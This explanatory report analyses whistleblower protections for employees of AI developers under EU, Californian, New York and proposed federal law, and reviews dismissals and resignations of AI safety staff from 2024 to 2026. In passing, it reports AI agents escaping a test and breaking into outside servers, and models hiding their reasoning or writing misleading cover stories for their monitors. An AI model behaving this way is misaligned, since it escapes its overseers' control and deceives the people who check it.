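The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to breaches of that Act since August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. For the tool's first eight months, people who used it to report a breach of the AI Act could not count on the Directive's protection.

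The Directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. Besides employees, it covers freelancers, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, shareholders, former staff and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the whistleblower's report.

It is narrower in what they may report, because a report must concern a breach, not just a danger. A breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without technically violating them. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test for systemic risks, reduce them and document the work for the AI Office. If the developer had hidden the failed sandbox test from the Office, the contractor could reasonably suspect a breach. If it had given the Office both results and left the failure out of the public version, he would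 probably have no breach to report, since the AI Act does not require developers to publish full safety cases.

To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. Someone who makes a reasonable mistake about what the AI Act requires is therefore still protected. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and respond within three months.

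The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public. The person must meet one of these conditions:

- he has reported to an authority, with or without trying the company first, and it has taken no appropriate action in the time allowed, which is normally three months;
- he has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
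- he has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

If an employee suffers harm at work after reporting a breach, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The employee can also reveal a trade secret if he meets the Directive's conditions and has reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to expose the breach.

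These protections work through national laws, so they mainly help staff in developers' European offices. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but if she is fired there, an American court is unlikely to apply Irish employment law.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would set a minimum level of protection nationwide. Grassley introduced it with five other senators from both parties, including Coons. The Office of Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* says the bill is meant to address severance and nondisclosure agreements at some AI companies that discourage people from making disclosures to the federal government, including Congress.

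The bill covers employees and independent contractors, current or former, and it applies to almost any employer, whatever the size of its models. They could report:

- a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology;
- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

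The bill sets no minimum for deaths or damage, so it could cover the medical chatbot that SB 53 leaves out. Employees and contractors would be protected when reporting to a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress but, as in California, not when going to the press or the public.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger don't have to show how their agency responded to it. Under the bill, the developer in the example could argue that it had responded by repairing the sandbox and repeating the test. Gitau and colleagues fear that any response, however cosmetic, would give a company a defence. They may overstate the problem, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe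 they are reporting such a failure. The engineer would have to prove only that she had good reason to think the repair was inadequate. But her case would still become an argument about the repair, which the company knows far more about than a court does.

Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, she could sue the employer and ask for a jury. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or send the dispute to arbitration first.

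The bill may leave whistleblowers much less time to act than the "up to six years to sue" that Gitau and colleagues praise. A whistleblower would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department before going to court, and the bill borrows its procedure for those complaints from an aviation statute that allows only 90 days to file, so someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer might be too late.

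#### Its status in December 2026

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The U.S. Senate referred its version, S.1792, to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions in May 2025. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which tracks the House version, H.R.3460, shows no action after that version's introduction the same month. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list the act among enacted laws on August 3.

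In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues therefore considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also found whistleblower protections in a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

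A separate House bill, described in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Jan Schakowsky, 2026), could help some of the same people. It covers those who disclose wrongdoing at businesses overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive practices at most American companies, including AI developers. The bill would therefore be more useful to an engineer who thinks her employer is deceiving its customers than to one who thinks it is reckless but honest with them.

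#### Federal moves to override state law

By overriding state AI laws, Congress could also remove protections that employees already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte that would override these laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override them, while placing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot repeal them.

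SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. How much protection employees would lose depends on the wording of the federal law, since Congress could exempt whistleblower rules or replace them with its own. General employment laws such as section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York would probably remain in force because they are not about AI. Bores's decision to rely on the Labor Law may therefore prove safer for employees in New York. In California, the engineer would lose her protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

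### What happens to the engineer and the contractor

The table applies each law to the failed sandbox test. It assumes that each person works where the law applies.

| | Tells a manager | Tells a regulator | Tells a journalist or posts in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: engineer | Yes, if her job includes safety risks and the danger could be catastrophic | Yes, on the same conditions, if she tells the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
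| SB 53: contractor | No | No | No |
| New York's Labor Law (the RAISE Act probably adds nothing): both | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, usually after trying to alert a supervisor | No |
| EU rules: both | Only if they reasonably suspect a breach of the AI Act or its purpose | Only if they reasonably suspect such a breach | Only if they also meet a condition for public disclosure |
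| Federal bill, if it passes: both | Yes, if they reasonably think the developer failed to respond properly to the danger | Yes, on the same condition, and they may also tell Congress | No |

The contractor has the most to worry about in California, even though he may have run the test himself. The developer can decline to renew his contract, and he would have trouble showing that it did so to punish him.

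The engineer and her colleague would both be safer if the omission were illegal, and it may not take much to make it so. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the engineer had reasonable cause to believe the safety case was misleading in this way, she would not also have to show that the danger was catastrophic. A colleague who was not a covered employee could report the violation to the government under section 1102.5. A developer that publishes a detailed safety case therefore gives its employees more grounds for a protected disclosure than one that publishes almost nothing.

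The last column matters most for Kokotajlo's proposal. None of these laws gives general protection to an employee who publicly criticises a published safety case, because she discloses nothing new. She would have to rely on the company's promise or, in some circumstances, on labour law.

### The dispute over wider cover

Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill still leaves out some of the people best placed to notice a problem. Outside organisations often test models before release under unpaid partnerships with developers. Their researchers might see a developer report only its favourable results or set up a test so that the model performs badly. But they work for the testing organisation, so the bill may not protect them if the developer retaliates. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

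They also want to protect people who report violations of state AI laws, help a colleague make a disclosure, or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. They would count it as retaliation if an employer withdrew a worker's visa sponsorship because of a disclosure. The many AI researchers on work visas have an unusually strong reason to keep quiet, because someone on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country.

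Developers can reasonably worry about their trade secrets. A contractor may test models for several competitors in the same year, so he knows more secrets than most employees and has less loyalty to any one company. The federal bill would let him tell what he knows to any member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a developer could do little if one of them read its secrets aloud on the House or Senate floor.

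Exposing trade secrets or creating security risks is less of a concern when employees report to regulators. SB 53 keeps their reports out of public records and tells officials to consider both risks before passing the reports on. Given these protections, a developer that objects to a contractor telling the Attorney General about a failed test is mostly trying to keep the Attorney General from finding out about it.

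A better argument for caution is that developers choose whether to let outsiders in. If every visiting researcher gained a legal right to report them, some developers might invite fewer researchers or show them less. Gitau and colleagues answer by pointing to federal contractors' employees, whom Congress has protected for years. But the government sets the terms on which it hires contractors, whereas an AI developer can usually cancel a voluntary test. The risk would be smaller if the law also required outside testing.

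The federal bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which leaves unsettled whether it covers some reports that reveal trade secrets. The immunity in federal trade-secret law would probably not cover a report about the sandbox test, because the test broke no law. A developer could argue that the engineer acted unlawfully by handing over technical details, and so lost the bill's protection. A court might well reject this argument, because it would defeat the bill's purpose of letting people report dangers that break no law. Congress could prevent the argument by extending the immunity to anything the bill allows people to report.

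#### Going public

Gitau and colleagues would also protect public disclosure, except of classified information. Their conditions are much like the EU's, but a failed report inside the company could be enough to qualify.

Federal employees in the United States already have something like a right to go directly to the public. Such a right has been called unprecedented in the country, which is true of most private employment. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights to save money, and the government later dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim whistleblower protection, because an agency's regulation had forbidden the disclosure but no statute had.

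An air marshal's secrets can be at least as dangerous as an engineer's, so MacLean's case weakens the claim that protection for public disclosure is unworkable. The case also shows why such protection is difficult, because a hijacker would want to know about a plan to leave flights unguarded, and MacLean had to judge for himself whether publicity would do more good than harm. The government dropped the plan after members of Congress objected. An engineer who describes how a model escapes from its sandbox would have to make a similar judgement, probably with less certainty about who might use the information.

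### How retaliation complaints turn out

The Labor Department sends most retaliation complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the anti-retaliation rules in more than 20 federal statutes. If the AI bill passes, AI workers' complaints would probably go there too.

OSHA's record with Sarbanes-Oxley is discouraging. For *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the Act's first three years. Only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at OSHA, and 6.5% won on appeal within the Labor Department. He concluded that officials had read the law strictly and sometimes misapplied it. Gitau and colleagues cite a complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that the department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of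 a public company. Congress amended the Act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

These figures do not mean that an honest whistleblower has only a 3.6% chance of success. Filing a complaint is free, and some people fired for poor work will sincerely believe that the company retaliated against them. Companies may also settle the strongest cases. In a 2009 report, the Government Accountability Office found that about a fifth of the whistleblower complaints OSHA closed in 2007, under all its statutes, ended favourably for the employee, nearly always through a settlement. A settlement can be a good result for the employee, but it usually leaves the public without a finding about what the company did.

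The dismissals over subsidiaries are harder to explain away because they depended on the definition of an employee, not on whether the company had retaliated. That definition is also the weak point of SB 53. The same thing could happen to someone who works for an AI developer made up of many companies with similar names, as several are.

Even a winning case can take too long to help. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, an analyst, in 2012 after he told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his research. A jury found for him in 2017. An appeals court threw out the verdict, and in 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that a whistleblower need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. In 2025 the appeals court found a different fault in the jury's instructions and ordered another trial, thirteen years after his dismissal. The Supreme Court's ruling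 should make it easier for AI workers to win under any statute with the same standard, but few engineers would choose to go through a case as long as Murray's.

Retaliation against the most employable people would also cost a company very little, because courts normally subtract what a person earned elsewhere when they calculate lost pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer out of work for a year, twice her lost pay would come to about $1.1 million, or roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if the court decided that equity did not count as pay. If she found an equally good job after two months, she would be owed about four months' pay. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose adding fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue.

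### Financial rewards

Some laws pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money it recovers, typically 15% to 30%.

The best-known evidence that rewards work comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17%, more than the SEC (7%) or auditors (10%). The media and industry regulators each exposed 13%.

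Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the rewards had led to many frivolous suits.

The difference is large, but rewards may not explain all of it. Health care fraud often consists of false bills, which a clerk can recognise and copy, while accounting fraud at a manufacturer may be visible only to a few executives. The sample also excludes undiscovered frauds. Still, employees had good reason to want compensation. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties.

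Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so if California paid employees 30% of its fines, the most anyone could receive for a single violation would be $300,000, a little over half the median annual pay at Anthropic. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a federal fine of 1% of revenue could reach $50 million, and 30% of that would be $15 million.

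Large rewards could tempt people to wait until a small problem had grown, or to skip the internal channel that might have fixed it quickly. They also suit fraud better than safety, because they are paid out of penalties and lawful risks carry none. The engineer and the contractor who saw the model escape during a test would earn nothing by reporting it, while an AI worker who could show that her employer lied to investors about that test might receive a large reward.

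## Employees who spoke out, 2024 to 2026

Most employees who have warned about AI safety did so without clear legal protection. Some lost their jobs, while others kept theirs after criticising their employer in front of millions of people. It is hard to tell why their outcomes differed, partly because companies rarely explain dismissals in detail.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to thezvi, who summarised a 2024 podcast interview with him, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo warning that spies, especially Chinese ones, could steal OpenAI's model weights and research secrets. After a major security incident he sent the memo to the board, and HR gave him an official warning for it. He says that when OpenAI later dismissed him, someone told him the memo was the reason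 he was being fired rather than warned again.

By his account, the official reason was a leak. Six months earlier he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers, after removing the parts he considered confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public. It also faulted him for not remembering who had received the document.

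The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, over leaks. According to Silicon UK, the dismissals followed an internal investigation, and it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his dismissal. She also said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

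These accounts can be reconciled, since the leak could be real even if the memo prompted the search for it. A company that resents a memo may search an employee's messages more thoroughly than usual, and someone who often talks to outside researchers will probably have sent something the company can object to.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the Wall Street Journal broke the story on October 1. All three worked on safety, and two had jobs that required them to talk to outsiders.

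After its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several developers to commit to keeping their models monitorable. This mostly means being able to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, which safety staff rely on to catch bad behaviour.

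Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. OpenAI dismissed Wang in the same week that it called safety cases its north star, in guidelines on safety documentation for training runs published on September 28. The timing may be a coincidence.

#### What each side says

The researchers say the company gave each of them a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.
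- Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Korbak and colleagues write that he removed sensitive details from his materials, checked in with his managers, and coordinated the work with board members and top executives.
- Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had once had permission to use the account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. It didn't. Messages from both accounts arrived in one inbox, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

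In an October 9 statement, OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

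#### What they dispute

Both sides accept that Korbak and Balesni talked a lot with outside organisations, which was part of their work. Wang admits opening an executive's email. The two sides disagree about whether any of this broke the rules, how clear the rules were, and whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. They could both be right, because a company can have a clear rule against sharing confidential information and still leave employees unsure how the rule applies to auditors it has invited to read its records.

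The researchers have given far more detail than OpenAI, and it counts in their favour that they did so in public, where the company could contradict them. But they are describing their own conduct, and none responded to NPR's interview requests. OpenAI may have decent reasons to say little, since a full explanation could reveal the information it was trying to protect or expose the company to a defamation claim.

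Wang's account supports OpenAI's claim that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, since her problem with the inbox had nothing to do with METR. If her account is complete, however, dismissal was a very harsh response to an accident she had reported herself.

METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. METR needs OpenAI's cooperation to do its work, so little can be inferred from its silence.

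Rumours inside the company made things worse. On September 1, The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being the source and say the article damaged their own efforts to limit such techniques. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. The article's source stayed anonymous, and other people came under suspicion.

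The dispute resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both cases OpenAI accused safety staff of mishandling information, and the staff replied that they had removed the sensitive parts before sharing anything and had followed the norms of the time. OpenAI may be using leaks as a pretext, or staff may keep overestimating what an informal norm allows. A written rule would have helped in either case, and Korbak and colleagues asked for one.

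#### What followed

The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors in the company, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and let safety staff continue talking openly with outside researchers. OpenAI rejected their account of their dismissals but said it agreed with their recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

OpenAI did not say in October which rule any of the three had broken. It could have described the rule without revealing the information, so that staff knew what to avoid. Wang said the lesson for her former colleagues was that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Whether or not she is right about the company's motives, employees who can't tell why a colleague was dismissed will avoid anything that might have been the reason.

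A lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce its investigators' findings, unless the researchers had agreed to arbitration. California generally gives employees at least two years to sue over a retaliatory dismissal. But if OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for being too candid with an auditor, it may not have broken any whistleblower law, because the auditor, METR, is not on SB 53's list of protected recipients. He would have a stronger case if he had also warned his managers about a catastrophic danger and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal.

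### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

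Coxon revealed no technical secrets. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly to the former employee's criticism: "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

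Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, posted his own thread. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Marks wrote that he was speaking for himself and not for the company.

Besides giving an opinion, Marks's remark reports what senior colleagues believe. Under Saunders's broad definition, that is confidential if they haven't said it publicly, and a strict employer might object to an employee sharing it. Anthropic does not seem to have punished either man, and Mills was still calling Hubinger the company's alignment lead in late November. It isn't clear whether either man showed his post to anyone at Anthropic before publishing it.

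The two posts came about a month before Anthropic hoped to list its shares, at a valuation that Nolan reports could approach $2 trillion. Anthropic still went public, although public criticism by senior staff is supposed to frighten investors and lawyers would presumably have preferred silence. This is only one example, and investors already knew that the company considered AI dangerous, but it suggests that companies can survive more candour than they fear.

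Hubinger agreed with what Coxon wrote about the danger but defended the company's efforts, whereas Coxon thought the company irresponsible. Someone who agreed with Coxon on both points would probably find it harder to stay, and perhaps harder to say so while still working there.

#### The hearing in New York

On October 5 Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that this could end in human extinction. Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified, according to WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists three critics as witnesses, Coxon, Alex Turner and Kokotajlo, all of whom had left their companies. The current employees at the hearing attended to represent their employers.

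The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies' representatives to estimate the probability of the worst catastrophe. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%. Hubinger had volunteered an estimate a month earlier. An official representative has to consider how an answer will look for the company, which is one reason to want employees to speak for themselves.

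Menin also invited current employees to come forward, on the record or in confidence. An engineer in San Francisco who accepted might not be legally protected. SB 53 does not list city councils among the recipients of protected disclosures, and California's older law protects testimony about lawbreaking but not about dangers that break no law. An employee in New York would be safer, because that state's Labor Law covers reports to elected local bodies.

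#### How much Coxon changed

Coxon's warnings strongly influenced public debate. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Within days, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had all said that AI development needed to slow down.

They might have said so without Coxon. Just before he resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a blog post calling for voluntary steps to slow down and for binding rules. In July, more than a thousand employees had signed a letter about slowing down. The Hugging Face attack had also already alarmed the industry. Coxon probably brought these worries to a much larger audience and made it harder for executives to stay out of the argument. When he testified a month later, Congress had still passed nothing, and President Trump had signed an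 agreement that relied on voluntary measures.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a senior position. He says he pressed for safeguards on Grok, the company's chatbot, and was fired by his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that neither company immediately responded to a request for comment.

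Kim went further when he testified before the New York City Council in October. According to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, he said he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons. He said the company had pressed him to bypass safety features and that his boss had told him safety work was useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. A SpaceX representative replied that she did not know about his dismissal. Menin told reporters she believed the representative was lying under oath.

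None of this proves why Ba dismissed him. Kim himself says in his complaint that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions, so the company might argue that its leadership wanted the same thing as Kim and that Ba had some other reason to dismiss him. Kim sued three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could do the most damage. The timing may have been a tactic, but it has no bearing on whether he is right.

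When a danger is itself legal, a whistleblower may have to argue that it will lead to illegal acts, as Kim does in his complaint. He claims that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, for instance by fomenting discrimination or spreading weapons of mass destruction. A court may find this too speculative, because he mostly predicted violations rather than reporting them. SB 53 would have protected a warning about a sufficiently specific catastrophic danger, even a lawful one, but it took effect about three months too late for him.

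Still, Kim's case could give the public more evidence than the others. If it goes ahead in the Santa Clara County Superior Court, his lawyers can demand emails and question Ba under oath. Readers can only compare public statements to judge whether OpenAI had good grounds for its October dismissals. If Kim's case settles, the public would lose this source of evidence, because companies usually insist on keeping the terms secret.

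### Speaking together and speaking anonymously

The July letter that preceded Coxon's resignation called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. NPR says over a thousand people at leading AI companies signed it, and Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. They credit Wang with coining "pacing", the term the letter made popular.

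An employee who signs with hundreds of others takes a much smaller risk than one who writes alone. If OpenAI had dismissed three of its 394 signatories at random, each would have had less than a 1% chance of being among them. If it had dismissed all 394, it would have lost a large number of researchers and drawn public attention to the reason. Companies don't choose at random, though, and a signatory who helped organise the letter would run a greater risk than someone who added a name on the last day.

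The signatories also asked for something their leaders could accept. Pachocki made a similar case in a September blog post, so we can infer little from the letter about how OpenAI would react if 394 people called its latest safety case inadequate. It would be hard to find that many people to sign such a letter anyway, because few employees will know details such as how long the hacking exercises ran, whereas hundreds can agree that the industry should be able to slow down.

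Some people may also sign letters because they are afraid not to. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of the company's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Aschenbrenner refused, partly because the letter did not call for an independent replacement board, and he recalls pressure to sign. As thezvi points out, if people sign to protect themselves, nobody can tell how many of them agree with the letter.

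Anonymity let Mills's sources reveal things that a named employee could hardly have said without losing her job. They described models that were hard to contain and said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

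Mills cites more than two dozen sources, a large number for a story like this, so it is unlikely that one person with a grudge invented it. But Mills describes them as familiar with the companies' internal debates, and some were outside the companies. Readers can't tell how many had worked with the models and how many had only heard about them, or ask a source what "hard to contain" means. If an engineer signed a criticism of a published document, it would reveal much less, but readers could check it.

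In their replies, the companies did not address most of the details. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, but it had reasons to do that before the story appeared, so the sources can't take credit for the delay.

### What the cases have in common

| Who | What they disclosed | To whom | Still employed? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
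| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Security concerns; a document with parts removed | The board; outside researchers | Yes | Dismissal, officially over a leak |
| Kim, 2025 | Warnings about Grok | His managers | Yes | Dismissal; a lawsuit in 2026 |
| The July letter, 2026 | A shared opinion | The public | Yes | Executives later backed slowing down |
| Coxon, 2026 | Opinions about both companies | The public; later the New York City Council | No | Worldwide attention |
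| Hubinger and Marks, 2026 | Opinions; what colleagues believe | The public | Yes | No known punishment |
| Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Information about safety work; they deny breaking any rule | METR and other outside organisations | Yes | Dismissal over sensitive information |
| Wang, 2026 | Nothing, by her account; she opened an executive's email | Nobody | Yes | Dismissal over sensitive information |
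| Mills's sources, 2026 | Confidential facts and opinions | A reporter, anonymously | Some of them | Replies from both companies |

#### Opinions and confidential facts

The employees known to have been dismissed in these cases had written memos, argued with managers or dealt with outside researchers. None had attacked their company in public before being dismissed. Those who publicly warned that their industry might kill everyone kept their jobs or left by choice.

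The obvious explanation is that AI developers tolerate opinions and punish leaks, as they have always said. This fits the cases reasonably well, though Kim's complaint, if true, would be an exception. Another possibility is that companies punish people for criticism and cite any rule violation they can find as the reason. A safety researcher who works with outsiders will have sent hundreds of messages, at least one of which probably broke a rule. Public attention may also protect people. Dismissing Hubinger the week after his post would have seriously harmed Anthropic, but few outsiders would notice the dismissal of an engineer who had complained only to her manager.

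Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing whether OpenAI also dismissed employees who shared the same kind of information but had never criticised anyone. If it did, it was enforcing a rule, but only the company has those records.

In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO. The company's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

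The people who spoke out under their own names and kept their jobs worked at Anthropic, while most of those who were dismissed had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic may be more tolerant of criticism, but its chief executive was publicly making a similar argument about slowing down, so Hubinger and Marks were not really opposing the company's leadership. No Anthropic employee seems to have called one of its Risk Reports misleading, so it is unclear how the company would respond.

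#### Leaving and staying

People who resign can say things that would be awkward for a current employee, and giving up a well-paid job shows that they mean it. In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years to work with fewer constraints. Fortune (2024) reports that he complained the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research. His case is the most relevant to prior approval, because he objected to the employer's control over what he published rather than to the danger of any particular model.

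David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October 2026. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, an October 2026 article by Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Few people could have been better placed to identify the parts of a published safety report that deserved suspicion. A policy permitting unvetted criticism would be most useful if people like him used it to point out those parts while they still worked at the company.

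An employee can resign only once, however, and then stops learning about the company from the inside. Coxon could describe Anthropic as it was in September 2026, but he will know less about each later model. Employees who stay can comment on each new safety case and argue with colleagues before a decision is final. But they depend on the company for their income, so readers may wonder what they are leaving out.

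Coxon and Hubinger were more convincing together than either would have been alone, because Coxon had no job left to protect and Hubinger had no reason to exaggerate the problems of a company he had chosen to stay with. If Anthropic had forbidden Hubinger to reply, Coxon's description of what his colleagues believed would have been much easier to dismiss.

### Cases the public never hears about

These cases are not a fair sample of what happens to AI workers who raise concerns. Reporters write about dismissals and dramatic resignations, but not about concerns that are resolved internally, such as when an engineer tells her manager that a test is too short and the manager extends it.

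Publicly known cases can overstate how often employees who raise concerns are dismissed. Suppose 100 employees raise serious concerns and their company dismisses 10 of them. If the public hears about 60% of the dismissals and 2% of the other cases, it will know of about 6 dismissals and 2 cases that ended without one. About three quarters of the known cases will have ended in dismissal, compared with 10% of all cases.

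Other omissions make things look better than they are. An employee who accepts a settlement may promise never to mention the dispute. A contractor whose contract ends may not know why. Newspapers wouldn't report that a manager had stopped inviting someone to meetings, and people who are too frightened to speak aren't counted. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring became known only because reporters obtained their emails.

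The known cases also come mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, which get the most press attention and have many staff who care about AI risk. Hardly any come from Google DeepMind and Meta, but this does not show that they treat critics better. A comparison would need figures on what happens to employees who speak out, and no developer publishes them.

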